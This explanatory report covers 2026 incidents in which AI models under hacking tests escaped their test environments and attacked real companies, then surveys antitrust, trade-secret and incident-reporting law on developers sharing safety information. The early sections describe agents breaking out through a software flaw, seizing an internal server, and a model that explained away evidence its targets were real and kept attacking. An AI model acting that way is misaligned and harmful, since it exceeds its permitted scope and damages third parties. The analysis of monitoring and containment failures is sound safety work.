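But the shared name can't explain everything. Irregular traces the problem to one test scenario, while Anthropic says its first three cases came from three different scenarios. The cases had the open connection in common. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* concludes that the problem lay in the supply chain for tests, not in four separate model failures. That is only partly right, because Anthropic later found that its models had also explained away good evidence that they were on the real internet.

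The break-ins were easy to miss. A log from a hacking test is full of attacks that the model was meant to make, and Irregular says that the incidents occurred in fewer than 1 in 10,000 advanced simulations, usually after hundreds of steps. Anthropic's first search found six such runs among 141,006. If a reviewer had checked 1,000 of those runs at random, the chance of including even one of the six would have been

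1 − (1 − 6/141,006)¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 4%.

A 50% chance would have required about 16,300 runs. Anthropic had generally reviewed only a sample of its test records, and only after the tests ended. Irregular worked with all four developers, so it was better placed to see a pattern, but it didn't notice the problem until Anthropic's search either.

The other two cases had different causes. The Irish Times links Irregular to the break-in at Hugging Face, but OpenAI describes that incident as happening in an internal test and treats the Irregular case as separate. OpenAI's models got out through a previously unknown flaw, so checking the settings would not have been enough to stop them. AISI had deliberately turned on internet access so that the models could download tools as a human attacker would. It told the models which networks to attack, but not what they were allowed to do on the internet.

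### Could a warning have prevented later cases?

No developer could have warned the others about Irregular's open connection before late July, because neither the developers nor Irregular knew about it. By then, the known cases from January, April and May had already happened. More sharing among developers would not have prevented any of them unless somebody had first examined the test records more closely.

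If Anthropic had noticed the January break-in at the time and told Irregular, Irregular could have closed the connection before Claude reached anyone in April and before Gemini broke into three companies in May. OpenAI's and Meta's cases are undated, so the warning might have prevented those too. One developer's prompt report to a shared supplier could therefore have protected three of its rivals without the developers contacting each other.

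OpenAI had earlier warnings of its own. Around 26 May, an internal team saw an agent reach the internet when it should not have been able to. On 27 June a monitoring tool flagged activity from a hacking test, but the staff on call advised that the test could continue. On 5 July responders found that agents had taken control of an internal server, and they took the server offline. OpenAI reported the flaw to the software's maker, JFrog, the next day and restarted the tests on 7 July. By 8 July agents were on the internet again. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company missed some of these signs and failed to act on others.

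The first failure to share information occurred within OpenAI. According to its report, the significance of the communication between the agents was "not apparent to leaders responsible for incident detection and response". A channel for reporting near misses, such as the SAFE exchange proposed in August, would not have helped unless somebody at OpenAI had recognised the June alert as a near miss.

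Anthropic found its first three cases on 24 July, three days after OpenAI's announcement. If OpenAI had warned other developers on 6 July, when it wrote to JFrog, and Anthropic had reacted equally fast, then by 9 July Anthropic would have found any of these cases that had already happened, 15 days sooner than it did. The affected organisations could then have repaired their systems sooner. Anthropic's July post gives a date only for the earliest of the three cases, so a warning in early July might also have prevented one of the others.

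The AISI test is the incident that faster sharing could most plausibly have prevented. By Friday 24 July, Anthropic knew that one of its models, Claude Mythos 5, had attacked real systems during a test. AISI began its own test the next day, and Anthropic has confirmed that Mythos 5 was among the models that misbehaved. Models from a lab other than OpenAI accounted for 17 of the 19 events that AISI identified. In its July post, Anthropic mentions notifying Irregular and the three organisations on the Monday, but doesn't mention notifying its other testers. A call on the Friday to everyone testing Mythos 5 without its usual safeguards could have given AISI a reason to wait.

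Another report of a break-in might not have been enough. OpenAI had already announced the break-in at Hugging Face and named GPT-5.6 Sol as one of the models responsible. AISI tested that model with internet access four days later, and the model was responsible for the other two events. A more specific warning about what to put in a model's instructions might have helped more. Anthropic published such advice on 30 July, two days after AISI stopped the test.

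### What outside investigators could examine

OpenAI asked two independent research organisations, METR and Redwood Research, to study how its models behaved. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) notes that their 91-page analysis covers only 7 to 13 July, at OpenAI's request. That was the right week for understanding how the agents worked together, but it excluded the alerts of May, June and early July and the days in which OpenAI and Hugging Face worked out what had happened. Most of what outsiders know about OpenAI's missed warnings therefore comes from OpenAI, which deserves some credit for publishing an unflattering account.

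Anthropic gave METR broader terms. Under an initial eight-week agreement, METR may examine records from outside the period of the incidents and interview employees, who may share confidential information. This should make it easier to find out why nobody noticed the incidents for so long.

In a follow-up letter to Anthropic, posted on Rep. Casar's website, members of Congress also object that nothing in the company's answers suggests its own systems would ever have caught the incidents. Anthropic's account supports this, since the search began only because of OpenAI's announcement. This is also good evidence for sharing information, because one public post by a rival led Anthropic to find break-ins that its own monitoring had missed for months and, through Irregular, led to discoveries at three other developers.

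### What the companies changed

Besides the training pauses, OpenAI changed how it handles alerts. It is extending automated monitoring of its models' reasoning and actions to all work in which a model can use tools, and aims to notify staff within 30 minutes of worrying behaviour. Staff who respond to a serious alert should pause the activity if they can't establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. In June they had let the test continue. OpenAI claims that its current system would have alerted its security team more than a day before the models breached Hugging Face, leaving time to stop the test or warn Hugging Face. But OpenAI made that judgement with hindsight, about an attack it already knew about.

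Anthropic has asked everyone who tests its unreleased models with reduced safeguards against hacking to follow a common set of practices. Test environments should have no internet access by default, and testers should verify this before every evaluation. They should tell the model what it may not do, not just that it has no internet access. They should monitor each run as it happens and stop any that goes out of bounds. Anthropic says it will regularly publish what it learns about its models' behaviour, with clear criteria for what it reports and when.

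The testers also made changes. Irregular is expanding its manual review of test records and plans to check repeatedly that its invented names don't match real ones. AISI changed its testing rules, according to MLex's *OpenAI, Anthropic incident prompts UK evaluation overhaul as AI risk shifts* (2026). Google gave its account in statements to reporters, and these contain much less information that other developers could use.

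These changes mostly concern detection and containment, which is sensible because the longest delays were there, but they do less about warning others. OpenAI's new procedure will specify who decides whether to notify affected parties, and the company has promised clearer notification rules for outside tests. However, neither that procedure nor Anthropic's list of practices, as published, sets a deadline for telling other developers.

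### The case for waiting

Anthropic's experience also shows the danger of publishing quickly. In its July post, six days after it found the first three cases, it judged them closer to operational failures than to alignment failures, because Claude had believed its targets were part of the exercise. In September it withdrew much of that judgment. Its researchers had rerun Mythos 5 from various points in the incident with clearer signs that the systems were real, and the model usually kept attacking until the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic now thinks its models were reckless and interpreted evidence in ways that justified continuing. It acknowledged that it should not have made such strong claims in July, and attributed them partly to its wish to disclose the incidents promptly.

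Because of the mistake, other developers who relied on the July account might have checked their network settings and assumed that their models were fine. The first search had also missed the January case. Anthropic then scanned about 481 million records and had Claude review the 9.2 million that looked suspicious, but found no other cases as serious as the four it knew about.

OpenAI's first account needed correction as well. On 21 July OpenAI (2026) said that a "pre-release model" had taken part, which readers could easily take to mean a forthcoming product. A week later it explained that the model was a research prototype it had never meant to release. It also disclosed that its models had used accounts on four other services during the attack.

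A detailed early report can expose a flaw that other companies have not yet fixed. To limit this risk, OpenAI first described the type of software its models had broken through, and named the product a week later. Anthropic was able to begin its search without the name, two days after the first announcement, knowing only that a rival's models had escaped from a test and reached a real company. That information was the most helpful part of the warning, and it was also fairly safe to publish.

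Google gave a different reason for staying silent. It argued that the models had done no damage and had stopped once they identified the companies as real. According to ETV Bharat's *Google Confirms Gemini AI Hacked Three Companies During Cybersecurity Test* (2026), it also argued that its safety checks had worked as intended. By August, Anthropic had described the misconfiguration and Irregular had fixed it, so Google's silence probably left few other systems exposed. But a model that stops once may not stop the next time. One of Anthropic's models also gave up its attack after identifying the target as real, and when researchers reran the episode, it carried on in most of the attempts. Other developers would have learned something from knowing whether Gemini would also carry on in reruns.

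The arguments for delay apply mainly to public explanations of why a model misbehaved, which took Anthropic more than a month to get right. They are much weaker for a private message telling a tester to disconnect a machine. Anthropic had enough information to send that message on 24 July but sent it three days later. Irregular told its customers privately, then waited for their comments before publishing its account. It now wants developers and testers to agree in advance how they will share evidence such as test records, so that they don't have to negotiate this during an emergency.

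## Does antitrust law stop AI developers from sharing security knowledge?

Antitrust law probably allows most warnings about attacks, but it might forbid an agreement to slow down development. Because it limits what competitors may tell each other and agree on, a company lawyer may want to read a warning before an engineer at Google sends it to a counterpart at OpenAI. The main US statute is the Sherman Act of 1890. Its first section forbids agreements that unreasonably restrain trade, and it has no general exception for safety or security.

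### Why courts worry when rivals talk

Competition depends partly on rivals not knowing one another's plans. Suppose OpenAI wants to raise its subscription price from $20 to $25 a month. It has to worry that customers will leave for Google, unless Google has privately mentioned that it plans the same increase. In that case OpenAI can raise its price safely, and customers of both companies pay more, even though neither company promised anything. Release dates are sensitive for the same reason. A developer that knows its rival's next model is six months away has less reason to hurry, or to cut the price of the model it already sells.

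Some agreements, such as those to fix prices or divide up customers, are illegal *per se*. A court condemns them without asking whether they did any harm or had a good purpose, and the people responsible can go to prison for up to ten years. Courts judge most other agreements under the "rule of reason", weighing the harm to competition against the benefits and considering whether the companies could have achieved them in a less restrictive way.

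Exchanges of information usually fall under the rule of reason, but they can still be illegal. In *United States v. Container Corporation of America* (1969), the Supreme Court ruled against makers of cardboard boxes that gave one another their latest prices on request, even though they had not agreed to charge the same prices. Nine years later, in a case about plasterboard, the Court said that exchanging prices is not always illegal, because it can make a market work better. Courts consider what the information is, how recent it is and how many companies compete in the market. The last factor weighs against frontier developers because there are so few of them.

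A good motive may not protect an agreement between competitors from antitrust law. The National Society of Professional Engineers banned its members from competing on price, arguing that cheap engineering would lead to dangerous buildings. The Supreme Court rejected this defence in 1978, holding that companies cannot justify an agreement by claiming that competition itself is harmful. This precedent is awkward for AI developers because the main argument for an agreed slowdown is that competition makes AI more dangerous.

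### A warning, a shared test and an agreed delay

Suppose Google sends OpenAI the network addresses and payment patterns of accounts that tried to get help with malicious software. The message contains nothing about prices or products, and OpenAI still decides for itself whether to close any accounts. A court would almost certainly apply the rule of reason, and would find a clear benefit and little harm. The legal risk rises if the message includes customer lists or sales figures. It rises much more if the companies also agree not to serve a particular customer, because that could be a group boycott, which is sometimes illegal *per se*.

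A common safety test needs more care. Competitors may develop standards together, and a shared test saves each of them from designing its own. But companies can also use a standard to exclude a rival. In the 1980s, makers of steel electrical conduit packed a meeting of a fire safety association with new members, who voted down a proposal to approve plastic conduit. The Supreme Court let a plastics manufacturer's antitrust verdict stand in *Allied Tube & Conduit v. Indian Head* (1988). *The "Safety" Cartel*, published in the newsletter aicentral, describes a similar danger in AI, because a company that helps to set a safety threshold can influence when a competitor's model reaches the market. Developers can reduce this risk by publishing the criteria and letting others help to write them. They can also leave each company to decide what to do about a bad result, because an agreement not to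 release models that fail is also an agreement to limit what they sell.

An agreement to delay releases is the hardest kind to defend. Any developer may postpone a model on its own, as OpenAI did with GPT-6.1 Astra. But if OpenAI, Anthropic and Google agree not to release new models before June, customers lose the chance to buy a better product sooner from whichever company would have been first. Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements*, a law firm's guide for companies considering such arrangements, warns that courts could treat them as agreements to restrict output or slow innovation. Just Security's *Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration* adds that even coordinated limits on who gets early access to a model could be illegal *per se*, and that public safety arguments tend to fare badly under the rule of reason.

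The car industry shows why antitrust enforcers are suspicious of cooperation between competitors. In the 1950s, American carmakers agreed to share patents on equipment that reduces pollution. In 1969 the Justice Department sued them, alleging that they had used the arrangement to hold back the equipment's development and installation. The companies settled without admitting the charge.

Developers can more safely ask the government to impose a delay than agree on one themselves. The Supreme Court has protected joint lobbying since 1961, even when the companies want a law that would restrict competition. A delay that Congress required would not depend on any agreement between developers.

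### Existing protections and their gaps

Companies had similar worries about sharing information on ordinary cyberattacks. In April 2014 the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which both enforce federal antitrust law, issued a joint statement to reassure them. The agencies said they did not believe antitrust was or should be "a roadblock to legitimate cybersecurity information sharing". The statement covers technical material such as threat indicators and defensive measures. It is a good guide to how they would view a warning about a hacker's accounts, but it does not address developers agreeing on a common release date.

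The statement also has limited legal force. It describes how two agencies intend to enforce the law and does not bind state attorneys general or private plaintiffs. A customer or competitor that wins a federal antitrust suit can recover three times its losses. Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* points out that courts may find agency guidance persuasive in such a suit but do not have to follow it.

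Congress went further 20 months later with the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015, which exempts private companies from antitrust law when they exchange cyber threat indicators or defensive measures, or help one another against a cyberattack, for cybersecurity purposes. The exemption therefore covers sharing an address used to break into Google's servers. It is less clear whether it covers sharing a jailbreak that produces instructions for a biological weapon, because the Act defines a threat by its effect on information systems, which the jailbreak may not harm. The definition also excludes conduct that only violates consumer terms of service, which might describe some adversarial distillation.

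The Act has lapsed twice recently, from 30 September to 12 November 2025 and again for a few days around the start of February 2026. According to MeriTalk's *Industry Coalition Presses Congress for 10-Year Cyber Sharing Law Extension*, the current extension runs to 11 December 2026, and the House version of the annual defence bill would extend the Act through 2035. Thirty-five business associations asked Congress in November to keep that provision.

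The National Cooperative Research and Production Act offers weaker protection to a wider range of projects. It requires courts to apply the rule of reason to a qualifying joint venture. The act also limits damages to a plaintiff's actual losses if the participants notify the government. For a venture with a 1% chance of losing a suit over $100 million in losses, this would reduce the expected cost from $3 million under triple damages to $1 million, which lowers the risk but doesn't remove it.

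However, the notification process is designed for formal ventures, and Just Security argues that researchers who have just found a flaw rarely have time to set one up. The law also protects standards bodies only if their procedures are open and balanced, and this protection does not extend to the companies that take part. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic could therefore remain exposed under antitrust law even if the standards authority they are planning qualified.

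A company can also ask the Justice Department whether it intends to challenge a planned arrangement, and the department answers in a business review letter. In 2000 it cleared a plan by the Electric Power Research Institute for energy companies to exchange cybersecurity information. The FTC gives similar advisory opinions. Either process can take months, which may be acceptable for a permanent programme like the Frontier Model Forum's but is too slow for warning other developers about a jailbreak that already works.

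Companies could also consult the agencies' general 2000 guidelines on collaboration between competitors until the agencies withdrew them in December 2024. FTC Chairman Andrew Ferguson has complained that this "left millions of businesses in the dark". But the guidelines' main safety zone covered collaborations with no more than 20% of a market, so the largest AI developers probably lost less than smaller ones. The agencies sought comments on a replacement in early 2026 and had issued none by July, according to aicentral. In September the Justice Department was reportedly considering new guidance that would cover AI safety.

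A more powerful and less familiar option is section 708 of the Defense Production Act. Mondaq's *Antitrust Exemptions For Competitor Collaborations In The Spotlight* explains that the president can start a voluntary agreement among competitors. The agreement takes effect if the attorney general finds it necessary for national defence and sees no less restrictive alternative. The government must ordinarily publish it. President Trump has used this power in his second term for munitions and nuclear energy. Section 708 might protect a coordinated delay, though there are no published court decisions on how far the protection extends.

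### What the proposed exemption would allow

In July 2026 Senators Adam Schiff, a Democrat, and Jim Banks, a Republican, introduced a bill to fill some of these gaps. The U.S. Senate's *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act*, or S. 5105, would exempt cooperation on the potential for AI to do any of the following:

- be stolen, copied or turned into a weapon by China, Russia, North Korea, Iran or an organisation that one of them controls, in a way that seriously threatens national security;
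- give substantial help with a chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or offensive cyber weapon;
- disrupt critical infrastructure, with serious effects on security, health or safety;
- substantially reduce people's ability to oversee, contain or shut it down;
- improve itself, or help other AI improve, in a way that creates a substantial risk of one of these outcomes;
- be open to unauthorised access that creates such a risk or benefits one of the four countries.

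The break-in at Hugging Face would probably count, because OpenAI's models had escaped its control. A chatbot that encourages a user's delusions would not, so the bill has much the same gap as the Forum's agreement. Distillation is less clearly covered than the sponsors suggest. The Office of Senator Adam Schiff's one-page summary, *The Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act* (2026), leads with the Chinese campaigns against Claude. But DeepSeek and Moonshot are private companies, so a developer that relied on the first clause might have to show that the Chinese government controls or directs them. It could instead use the last clause, which covers systematic querying to copy a model, but it would have to show that the copying created a substantial risk of one of the listed harms.

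The bill would protect companies that exchange information or assistance about a covered risk, in good faith and exclusively for security purposes. It would also protect agreements between companies to delay or limit the release, development, training or testing of AI, if their exclusive purpose is to reduce a covered risk. Conduct can still meet the "exclusive" requirement if an insubstantial part of it has another purpose.

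The bill therefore covers coordinated delay, as did an earlier version that Rep. Bob Latta, a Republican, proposed in June. Latta's text, the House Rules Committee's *Amendment to Rules Committee Print 119–33* (2026), would have protected companies that exchanged information to coordinate a delay. The July Senate bill goes a little further by protecting the agreement itself. It also gives enforcers less power. Companies would have lost their protection under Latta's amendment if the attorney general or the FTC determined that they were acting in bad faith. The Senate bill would leave that decision to a court, and the FTC would no longer receive notice of a planned delay.

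Before starting a coordinated delay, companies would have to tell the head of the Justice Department's Antitrust Division in writing which risk they wanted to reduce and what they planned to restrict. They would not need approval or have to wait for a reply, and the bill sets no maximum length for the delay. The notice would be exempt from public records requests, so a small developer or a business customer might never learn that its suppliers had agreed to hold back their models. Section 708, by contrast, normally requires the government to publish an agreement.

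A company could still be sued. It would then have to prove that it more likely than not acted in good faith and solely for security. This should be fairly easy for a message that lists suspicious accounts. It would be harder for a joint delay, which nearly always also eases some commercial pressure on the participants. If a plaintiff found an email from an executive welcoming the chance to sell last year's model for another six months, the company could lose its protection. Companies that receive information would also need internal controls on how they use it.

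The attorney general could ask a court to stop a coordinated delay that would probably increase overall risk, even if the companies had acted in good faith. For example, the government might argue that a long American pause would let a less careful Chinese developer take the lead.

The Office of Senator Jim Banks' *Sens. Banks and Schiff Introduce Bill to Help American AI Companies* (2026) describes strict guardrails against price-fixing, market allocation and boycotts. The bill applies these exclusions to information exchanges but not to coordinated delays. Price-fixing would still fail the "exclusive purpose" requirement. Boycotts are a more realistic problem. If three developers agreed not to serve a suspected copier, the protection for information exchanges would not cover them, but they might claim the protection for coordinated delays by presenting the refusal as a limit on the use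 of AI.

The table applies each protection to the warning, the shared test and the agreed delay.

| Protection | Threat indicator | Common safety test | Agreed delay | Main gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2014 statement | Yes, for cyberattacks | Not addressed | Not addressed | Does not bind states or private plaintiffs |
| 2015 Act | Yes, for cyberattacks | Unlikely | No | Expires on 11 December 2026; doubtful for many jailbreaks |
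| National Cooperative Research and Production Act | Only within a qualifying venture | Partly | Unlikely | Limits damages but gives no exemption |
| Business review letter | Possible | Possible | Possible in theory | Slow; does not bind private plaintiffs |
| Defense Production Act, section 708 | Possible | Possible | Possible | The president must start the process |
| S. 5105 and H.R. 9914 | Yes, for covered risks | Probably; notice needed if the test limits releases | Yes, after notice | Not law |

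### Where the bill stood in early December

Latta submitted his amendment to the House's annual defence bill, which Congress has passed every year for decades. The House passed the defence bill on 22 July by 219 votes to 206, according to MeriTalk's *House Passes FY 2027 Defense Policy Bill, Sends NDAA to Senate*. The following day, Latta introduced a separate bill, H.R. 9914, which went to the Judiciary Committee. FastDemocracy's tracking page, *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act* (2026), showed no further action on H.R. 9914 by late August.

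The Senate's actions are less clear. *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill* (Gold, 2026) reported that senators "had secured" a narrow exemption earlier in the year, but its headline says only that they sought one. Both can be true, because a draft bill can include a provision that never becomes law. The Senate had not begun debating its defence bill when MeriTalk described the impasse in November.

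Leaders of the two chambers were still settling the final text of the defence bill on 4 December. Eastland reported in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* that the text could appear within days, and named three measures on chip exports that leaders had agreed to include. Her article does not mention an antitrust exemption. The exemption was therefore not law at that point, and it was unsettled whether the final bill would include it.

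If Congress leaves it out, S. 5105 and H.R. 9914 will expire when the current Congress ends in early January. Democrats will then control both chambers, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). The bills have sponsors in both parties, so someone could reintroduce them. One likely candidate is George Whitesides, a Democratic co-sponsor who is helping to lead a new House caucus on AI safety.

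### Rules on information exchange in Europe

An American exemption would not bind the European Commission, which enforces EU competition law against foreign companies whose conduct affects European markets. Article 101 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union covers both formal agreements and looser coordination, and a single meeting can be enough to establish coordination. Under the Commission's 2023 guidelines on cooperation between competitors, some exchanges are anticompetitive by nature, such as telling a rival about future prices. The Commission judges other exchanges by their effects.

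An exchange that restricts competition can still be lawful if it brings benefits that consumers share, goes no further than necessary and leaves enough competition in the market. Companies must judge this themselves, and a mistake can cost them up to 10% of their worldwide turnover. The EU's 2022 cybersecurity directive requires member states to let organisations exchange threat information voluntarily, but it does not exempt those organisations from competition law.

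A case about diesel cars suggests how the European Commission might treat AI developers. In 2021 it fined Volkswagen and BMW a total of €875 million for colluding over exhaust-cleaning technology with Daimler, which avoided a fine by reporting the others. The carmakers had agreed on the size of the tanks for a cleaning fluid, which assured each of them that the others would not clean exhaust better than the law required. They had not fixed prices. The Commission did not object to their joint work on quality standards for the fluid. By the same reasoning, AI developers could probably share a test for dangerous capabilities, but would risk a fine if they agreed that nobody's safeguards should exceed a certain level.

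### The argument over a waiver

In September 2026, Anthropic's Dario Amodei asked for a narrow antitrust waiver so that competing developers could coordinate on safety. PYMNTS's *Lawmakers Question AI Industry Push for Antitrust Waiver* reports that lawmakers, regulators and some smaller technology companies doubted the waiver because it could strengthen the largest firms. Sam Altman, by contrast, said OpenAI could work on safety without waiting for an exemption.

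Ferguson, the bluntest critic, told an audience in Washington that "Regulation plus antitrust exemption sure sounds like moat-digging". He worries that the leading companies would help write rules that smaller competitors can't afford to follow, while gaining permission to coordinate among themselves. Aidan Gomez, who runs Cohere, expressed a similar fear when he accused the largest American developers of forming a cartel in the name of safety. Critics have another reason for suspicion, which is that some of these companies own stakes in their rivals and profit when those rivals do well. Microsoft holds about 27% of OpenAI, according to aicentral, and both Amazon and Google have invested in Anthropic.

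Other officials thought an exemption was unnecessary. Stanley Woodward, who heads the Justice Department's Antitrust Division, cited the 2014 statement as a possible model and said that any frontier developer with a concern "would get a meeting". Jonathan Kanter, a former head of the division, argued that antitrust law does not prohibit legitimate cooperation on safety and security. Lina Khan, a former FTC chair, said that existing laws already deal with dangerous and untested products.

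Some of this disagreement arises because people are discussing different conduct. Kanter's argument is convincing for an exchange of jailbreaks, which courts would probably allow anyway, but it does not help a company that wants to agree on a slower pace of development. Koenig (2026) reported in October, in *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*, that AI companies had asked Congress and regulators for a broad exemption covering such agreements. A meeting with Woodward could clarify the government's view of such an agreement but could not prevent a private lawsuit.

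Whether the bill would help incumbents also depends on what they agree to. If OpenAI, Anthropic and Google only postponed their own models, Cohere would gain time to catch up, and the delay would mostly hurt customers. If they also set a test that big customers required every developer to pass, Cohere could lose sales to the companies that wrote the test. S. 5105 would let smaller developers share information too, but it would not guarantee them a place in any group. Congress could pass the protection for sharing first and debate coordinated delay separately. Google publicly supports the whole bill, though its statement emphasises threat intelligence, standards and benchmarks and does not mention delays.

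### Has legal fear kept developers from sharing?

The most specific evidence comes from Chris Meserole, the Frontier Model Forum's executive director. Just Security reports that he told Congress antitrust law had made the Forum's members cautious about even discussing how to identify distillation, and that they had "not had a conversation about how to counter it". This matches the legal risks fairly well, because describing a suspicious account is easy to defend, while agreeing on a joint response could look like a boycott.

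Just Security also reports that employees of leading developers often blame their companies' lawyers when speaking off the record. It cites a 2024 Institute for Law & AI analysis that predicted cautious legal teams would not let ordinary employees cooperate much with counterparts at rival firms. These accounts are plausible but hard to check, and they come mostly from people who want the law to change. Just Security's writers developed an earlier version of the proposal through the Law Reform Institute, which advised the bill's sponsors. The 2014 statement is more independent evidence about cybersecurity because the agencies had no bill to promote. They found that some companies were hesitating because their lawyers had warned them about antitrust.

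The companies have nevertheless shared a good deal without an antitrust exemption for AI. Forum members exchange jailbreaks under their 2025 agreement, OpenAI and Anthropic have tested each other's models, and both reportedly work with Google to detect distillation. Just Security's claim that American companies "are not collaborating with each other" against distillation is therefore too strong. Still, legal caution seems to have made sharing slower and narrower. The Forum spent much of a year on legal and technical preparation before its members signed the agreement, and such preparation would be much harder for a start-up with one lawyer.

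A developer may not want to tell a rival about an embarrassing flaw even when the law allows it, and antitrust law can also serve as an excuse. Sunny Gandhi of Encode AI, a group that supports the bill, argues that with legal protection companies would "lose the excuse for staying silent". But the falling use of the government's Automated Indicator Sharing service showed that legal protection alone is not enough to make people share. Protection would also have made little difference to the longest delays of 2026, because Anthropic did not know about its own break-ins for months and the testers it could have warned in July were not its competitors.

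The lapses in the 2015 Act could provide a better test of whether legal protection matters than anyone's recollections. If it matters much, companies should have exchanged fewer threat indicators during the six weeks in autumn 2025 when the exemption was gone, and more once Congress restored it. The government shutdown during those weeks would complicate the comparison, but it would have affected exchanges between private companies less than those that pass through a federal agency. A developer could also accept Woodward's invitation and request a business review letter for a specific plan to share signs of distillation. If the department approved the plan and the developer's rivals still declined to join, fear of federal enforcers would be a much less convincing explanation for their refusal.

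## What else keeps firms from sharing, and what can be done about it?

A developer with no antitrust worries could still have good reasons to keep a flaw to itself. The Frontier Model Forum warns that sharing loses its value quickly when companies fear it will bring penalties, help their competitors or get them sued. Removing details from a report can ease these fears, but the recipient often needs those details to fix the problem.

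### Trade secrets

Explaining why an attack worked often reveals something about the defence. Suppose Anthropic discovers that people can get past its filter by spreading a forbidden answer over several replies. If it explains this to Google, Google learns roughly how much of a conversation the filter reads at once. Sharing the explanation without a confidentiality agreement could also weaken Anthropic's legal position, because American law protects a trade secret only if the owner takes reasonable steps to keep it secret.

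Anthropic could instead send only the prompts and their success rate. Google could then test its own models without learning how Anthropic's filter works. But Google would have to figure out on its own why the prompts work, and might block only those prompts without fixing the underlying weakness.

Limits on use, like the ones in the Forum's agreement, make it safer to send the full explanation. But they are hard to enforce, because an engineer who has read about a rival's filter can't forget it when she designs her own. A large developer can restrict such reports to its security staff and record who opens them. This is harder at a start-up, where the people who handle security may also train the models.

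### Admissions and lawsuits

When a developer reports a failure of its own safeguards to a rival, it creates a written record that it knew of the failure by a certain date. Plaintiffs in American lawsuits can usually demand such records. A business customer could use one to argue that the developer kept selling a product it knew to be faulty, and an investor in a listed company such as Anthropic could compare it with what the company had told shareholders.

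The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) adds another risk to sharing. It forbids frontier developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from their models, with an exception for reasonable statements made in good faith. A developer that had privately warned a rival about a failure a week before reassuring the public would have a harder time showing good faith.

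Anonymous submission could help. Developers would send their reports to a trusted intermediary, which would remove the sender's name before passing them on. This works well for NASA, which hears from a very large number of pilots. But in a group of six developers, each recipient knows that a report came from one of the other five, and details about the model may narrow it down to one. A court could also order the intermediary to hand over the original report. NASA avoids this problem by returning the part of the form that identifies the pilot and keeping no copy, but an intermediary that did the same could not ask the developer follow-up questions.

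The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 exempts some sharing from antitrust law. Hunton's *Congress Extends Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 Through September 2026*, a law firm's summary, also lists safeguards on liability, public disclosure, legal privilege and regulators' use of the information. The liability protection covers the act of sharing. If OpenAI sends Google an attacker's network address, the Act can protect OpenAI from a lawsuit for sending it, but a victim could still sue over the attack.

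The Act's lapses and short renewals make it hard to plan long-term sharing around it, according to the law firm note *Congress Extends CISA 2015 Through September 2026* (Davis Wright Tremaine, 2026). *Cyber information-sharing law stuck in Senate stalemate* (Roll Call, 2026) reports that a longer renewal has stalled because Senator Rand Paul, who chairs the Homeland Security Committee, insists that it include a provision on speech.

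Congress could go further and keep the reports themselves out of court, as it has done in medicine. Since 2005, American law has protected the reports that hospitals send to patient safety organisations from use in most lawsuits, while leaving patients' medical records available as evidence. A similar rule for AI would protect a developer's warning to its rivals but not its logs of the incident. Victims would still lose useful evidence, because a frank explanation is much easier to use in court than logs. Protecting companies from liability for the incident itself would be riskier, since it could give them less reason to prevent the next one.

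### Duties to report

Reporting laws can discourage voluntary sharing because a company's duty to report usually depends on what it knows. The final version of New York's RAISE Act, in the State Senate's *S. 8828*, takes effect on 1 January 2027. It gives developers 72 hours to report a critical safety incident, starting when they determine that one has occurred or learn enough to reasonably believe that one has. If an engineer messages a rival about an incident on Monday and the company's lawyers don't file a report until Friday, the message could show that the company missed the deadline. Companies that receive warnings face a similar problem. If a warning from Google leads OpenAI to search its records, OpenAI may find an incident that it must report and would otherwise have missed.

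California's law counts four kinds of event as a critical safety incident:

- someone gains unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights, changes them or steals them, and this causes death or injury;
- a catastrophic risk, such as an AI-assisted attack that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does more than $1 billion in damage, causes actual harm;
- a developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or injury;
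- a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk.

California's law does not require developers to report a model's deception if it happens in a test designed to provoke it. New York's reporting triggers are much the same, and Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) describes the same exception for tests. The main difference is that New York requires a report within 72 hours, while California allows 15 days. Pozza, Scott and White, in *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, call the 72-hour rule one of several marked departures from California's law.

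The European Union's AI Act requires developers of the most advanced general-purpose models to report serious incidents, and its code of practice gives them a voluntary way to comply. The code's *Safety & Security Chapter*, which the Future of Life Institute reproduces online, sets reporting deadlines that depend on the harm. Meta declined to sign the code in 2025 but still has to comply with the Act.

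| | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act | EU code of practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | The four kinds of event above | Much the same four | A serious incident to which the developer's model contributed, or probably did |
| Deadline | 15 days from discovery | 72 hours from a determination or reasonable belief | 2 days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure, 5 for a serious cybersecurity breach, 10 for a death, 15 for other serious harm |
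| Imminent danger to life | 24 hours | 24 hours | No separate deadline |
| Protection from public disclosure | Exempt from public records requests | Exempt from public records requests | Confidential under Article 78 of the AI Act |
| Protection in court | None in the law | None in the reporting rules, though the Act creates no new right to sue | Reporting is "not an admission of wrongdoing" |

The American triggers for reporting are narrow. In California, a developer doesn't have to report the theft of a frontier model's weights unless someone is hurt. The break-in at Hugging Face injured nobody, so OpenAI would probably have had to report it only if its models had deceived the company. Under the European code, both stolen weights and cyberattacks can be serious breaches that developers must report within five days. If the code applied to the break-in, OpenAI had until 25 July to report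 it, and had already told the public by then.

All three sets of rules keep reports from the public, but officials can share them within government. California may send them to the legislature, the governor, federal authorities or other state agencies, and New York's office must consider sending them to the state attorney general, who enforces the Act. In *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*, act legal doubts whether the European principle that a report is not an admission will hold in practice. It compares the principle to the GDPR's treatment of data breaches, where reporting does not automatically lead to a penalty.

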